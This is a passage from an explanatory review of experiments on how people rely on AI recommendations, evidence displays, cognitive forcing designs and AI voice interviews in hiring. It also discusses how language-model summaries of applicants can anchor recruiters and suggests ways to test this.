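|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

When people saw evidence on all prices instead of a prediction, they agreed with the AI's mistakes about 21 percentage points less often. They also rejected right answers about 7 points more often, and they took no more time.

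The Brier score here is the squared error itself, so lower is better, unlike in Green and Chen's version. The group with evidence on all prices did significantly better than the other two, but all three groups did worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by putting 50% on every answer.

Recommendations also look worse when they come from an AI that is wrong half the time than they would from a more accurate one. The break-even rule from the mock verdicts gives a rough estimate of how accurate the AI would need to be. If everyone who departed from a wrong prediction chose the right price, showing the prediction would raise the share of correct answers by 6.6 points when the AI was right and lower it by 20.6 when the AI was wrong. Showing it would then produce more correct answers overall once the AI's accuracy passed about 76%. The true break-even point is probably lower, because some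 people must have chosen the other wrong price.

Everyone in the experiment worked with AI, so it isn't clear how many of the 53.3% would have made the same mistakes alone. But the evidence clearly misled people at least once. In a second experiment, 95 other participants explained their answers. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Participants chose medium, but the price was high. The AI's prediction was in effect the price with the greatest total weight, so anyone who added up the evidence could work out the prediction the researchers had hidden.

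The explanations also suggest that showing people evidence on all prices helped them notice when two were about equally well supported, which a single prediction did not reveal.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. They gave 290 people in Britain 20 puzzles, each asking whether a given theme was present among 16 words. The researchers prepared the AI's answers with GPT-4, and 70% of them were right. One group had no AI. Three groups got recommendations, one with nothing added, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

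The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. To look beyond it, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart (d′) from how much evidence they require before saying yes (c):

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose one recruiter invites 84% of suitable applicants and 50% of unsuitable ones, while another invites 50% of suitable applicants and 16% of unsuitable ones. Both have a d′ of 1, and if half the applicants are suitable, both are right 67% of the time. But the first recruiter's threshold is −0.5 and the second's is +0.5, so the first wastes the employer's time interviewing unsuitable applicants, while the second turns away half of the suitable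 ones.

Recommendations lowered people's thresholds by 0.19 on their own, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. The tools without a recommendation lowered them by 0.09, which was not significant. Adding evidence to a recommendation therefore did not remove its effect, and an employer who puts an evidence tab next to a match percentage may find the same. People who knew more about the task did it better, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

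Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", which may be too harsh. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is good depends on which mistake is worse, and it would be bad in their example of a forensic analyst, who might accuse more innocent people. The evidence tools' advantage over plain recommendations is also uncertain, since their effects differed by only 0.10, with standard errors of about 0.06.

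The evidence tools were much slower, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for plain recommendations. At those speeds, 200 decisions would take 2.7 hours instead of 1.6. Le and colleagues found no such delay, perhaps because their participants could see all the evidence without having to explore it.

Neither experiment involved judging people. A house or a word puzzle has no name or photo that might make someone like or distrust it from the start, so these results are a weak guide to whether on-screen evidence would prevent a premature verdict about an applicant.

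### Making people think before they see the answer

A less radical approach keeps the AI's recommendation but is designed to stop people accepting it quickly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs. In the first, people made their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they had to click a button to see it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

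The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions because it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful participant could notice that one was missing. Each participant tried two designs. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

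| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did far worse than people without AI. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss, but people using them still copied the wrong ingredient 48% of the time, down from 64%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a half-minute delay.

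Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so it must have led people to give fewer correct answers when the AI was right. The published averages imply that in those cases people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. By the break-even rule, showing the suggestion immediately would give more correct answers if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time, though rounding makes this figure very approximate.

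Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The direct comparisons are less clear. On five-point scales, people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 vs. 2.64), but did not trust them significantly less (3.72 vs. 3.91) or feel significantly less willing to use them (3.62 vs. 3.78). The stronger evidence of a trade-off is that people who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to trust and like the system less, though some of them may have done so simply because they noticed its mistakes. An employer can still expect some complaints about a slower, more complicated screen.

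Forcing also helped some people more than others. People who enjoy mental effort improved significantly at the whole task when the AI was wrong, while the rest improved significantly only at picking out the ingredient to remove.

### Explanations that leave out the answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from an AI's help. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. For each fact about nutrition, they answered one question before getting help, one with help and one afterwards. The researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible:

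improvement = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 60% to 76% has an improvement of 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40. (If the score falls, the researchers divide by the first score instead.) Each kind of help had its own experiment, with a comparison condition in which people heard only whether they had been right:

| Help | While getting help | Afterwards | Afterwards, comparison condition |
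|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but people learned significantly more than in the comparison condition only when they got an explanation without a recommendation. A repeat of the experiment gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think about the explanation because it was their only way to reach an answer. In the judgement-first order, people may have just accepted or rejected the AI's answer. If the result carried over to screening, it would matter to employers whose newer staff have never worked without a tool.

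The AI was always right, so the experiments can't show whether people would have caught a mistake. The explanations also came close to giving the answer. If someone reads that avocados are a significant source of fat and sees an avocado in one of the two meals, they know which meal to choose. People who judged house prices saw evidence for a price they weren't told. Nothing linked that evidence to an answer, and they often ignored it. A recruiter who reads "six years in payroll" likewise needs to know which job requirement it meets.

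### AI interviews and human decisions

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested a similar division of labour on real applicants. They worked with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. After an initial screening, they randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to offer a job.

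Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

The AI interviews gave the firm more employees who lasted a month, but people who started work must have stayed at about the same rate in both groups, because starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* wrongly reports that AI-interviewed applicants who started the job were 6% more likely to stay. The paper's 6% covers everyone who accepted an offer, and the AI-interviewed people in that group were also 6% more likely to start. A later version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall, which makes it less likely that recruiters had simply lowered their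 standards.

Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did. It may have done better partly because it covered more of the required topics. By the researchers' measure, 42% of AI interviews were comprehensive, compared with 39% of human ones, even though 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. Applicants also reported gender discrimination less often after AI interviews (3.3% compared with 6%).

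Another possible reason bears more directly on premature verdicts. In the human group, recruiters evaluated only the interviews they had conducted themselves. A recruiter who disliked an applicant in the first minute could ask harder questions from then on and then score the answers. In the AI group, the recruiter's first impression could not affect the questions. The experiment can't separate this effect from the quality of the AI's interviewing. That would require another group in which one recruiter conducted the interview and a different one made the decision.

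Recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores, mainly because fewer got low scores and more got middling ones. They also relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding whom to hire. The extra information took time to use. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study.

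The experiment shows that an AI can collect evidence for people to judge without making hiring worse by these measures. It does not measure anchoring, because recruiters in every group decided without an AI recommendation. According to the preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), the researchers varied who conducted the interview. To study anchoring, they could have had the AI score each interview and shown the score to some recruiters before they judged the interview, to some afterwards and to others never. Jabarian and Henkel cite earlier work by Mallory Avery and co-authors in which recruiters changed their assessments when they could see an AI's scores. This shows that the scores influenced recruiters, but not necessarily through anchoring. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues use a field experiment to study AI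 assessment together with online interviews that applicants complete without an interviewer.

### How a list of true facts can anchor

A tool that gives no recommendation still selects which facts to show. With the weights in the payroll example, all four facts give the applicant a 69% chance of doing well. Leaving out the certificate lowers the estimate to 53%, and leaving out the work sample as well lowers it to 27%. Leaving out the year without a job and the slowness instead raises it to 86%. Every statement in these summaries is true, but a recruiter who weighs each fact correctly will still reach a different verdict depending on which summary she reads.

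The order of evidence could matter even if the summary leaves nothing out, because an early leaning can distort how people read later evidence. The same software sets the order for every applicant, so a tendency to start with gaps in employment would affect the whole pool.

The wording of a language model's summary can also affect how a recruiter judges an applicant. A model might shorten the payroll applicant's reference to "careful worker" or to "concerns about speed", and a recruiter who read only the second version wouldn't know that the referee had praised her. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, points out that an incomplete answer may fail to demonstrate an ability without showing that the applicant lacks it. A summary that changes "did not mention tax returns" to "no experience of tax returns" presents missing evidence as evidence against the applicant.

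The same paper cites research showing that language models can be unexpectedly sensitive to controlled changes in their input. Two applicants with the same experience might therefore get different summaries if they describe it differently. The paper tests a system that takes into account whether there is enough evidence and whether the decision is stable. The system reached a usable assessment in 85% of cases, compared with 93% for a simpler method. It disagreed with the reference answers slightly less often (3.8%, compared with 4.5% for the simpler method), but those answers were provisional and partly AI-generated, so this doesn't show that the system was right more often.

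Checking only whom the employer invites could miss errors in the software's summaries of applicants. In a review of recruitment software, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) note that measures of ranking quality assess the order of applicants but not whether the evidence behind it is true. A recruiter might invite the right person despite a false summary, and the same software could then harm the next applicant with another.

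Some of these risks have plausible remedies. The tool could quote the reference instead of paraphrasing it, link each statement to its source, vary the order, and list missing information separately from unfavourable information. Someone who rates only the reference should see only the reference, not a summary of the whole file. But links help only people who use them, and participants in the Austrian dashboard experiment sometimes chose without opening any applicant's details.

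An employer could use past applications to measure how the order of information in a summary affects ratings. One group of recruiters would read a summary with the strengths first, another would read the same sentences with the weaknesses first, and a third would read only the original documents. Any difference beyond chance between the first two groups' average ratings would come from the order. Comparing them with the third group's ratings would show which summary, if either, leads recruiters to the judgements they make from the original documents. A court could do the same with closed cases and summaries of police reports, without affecting any defendant.
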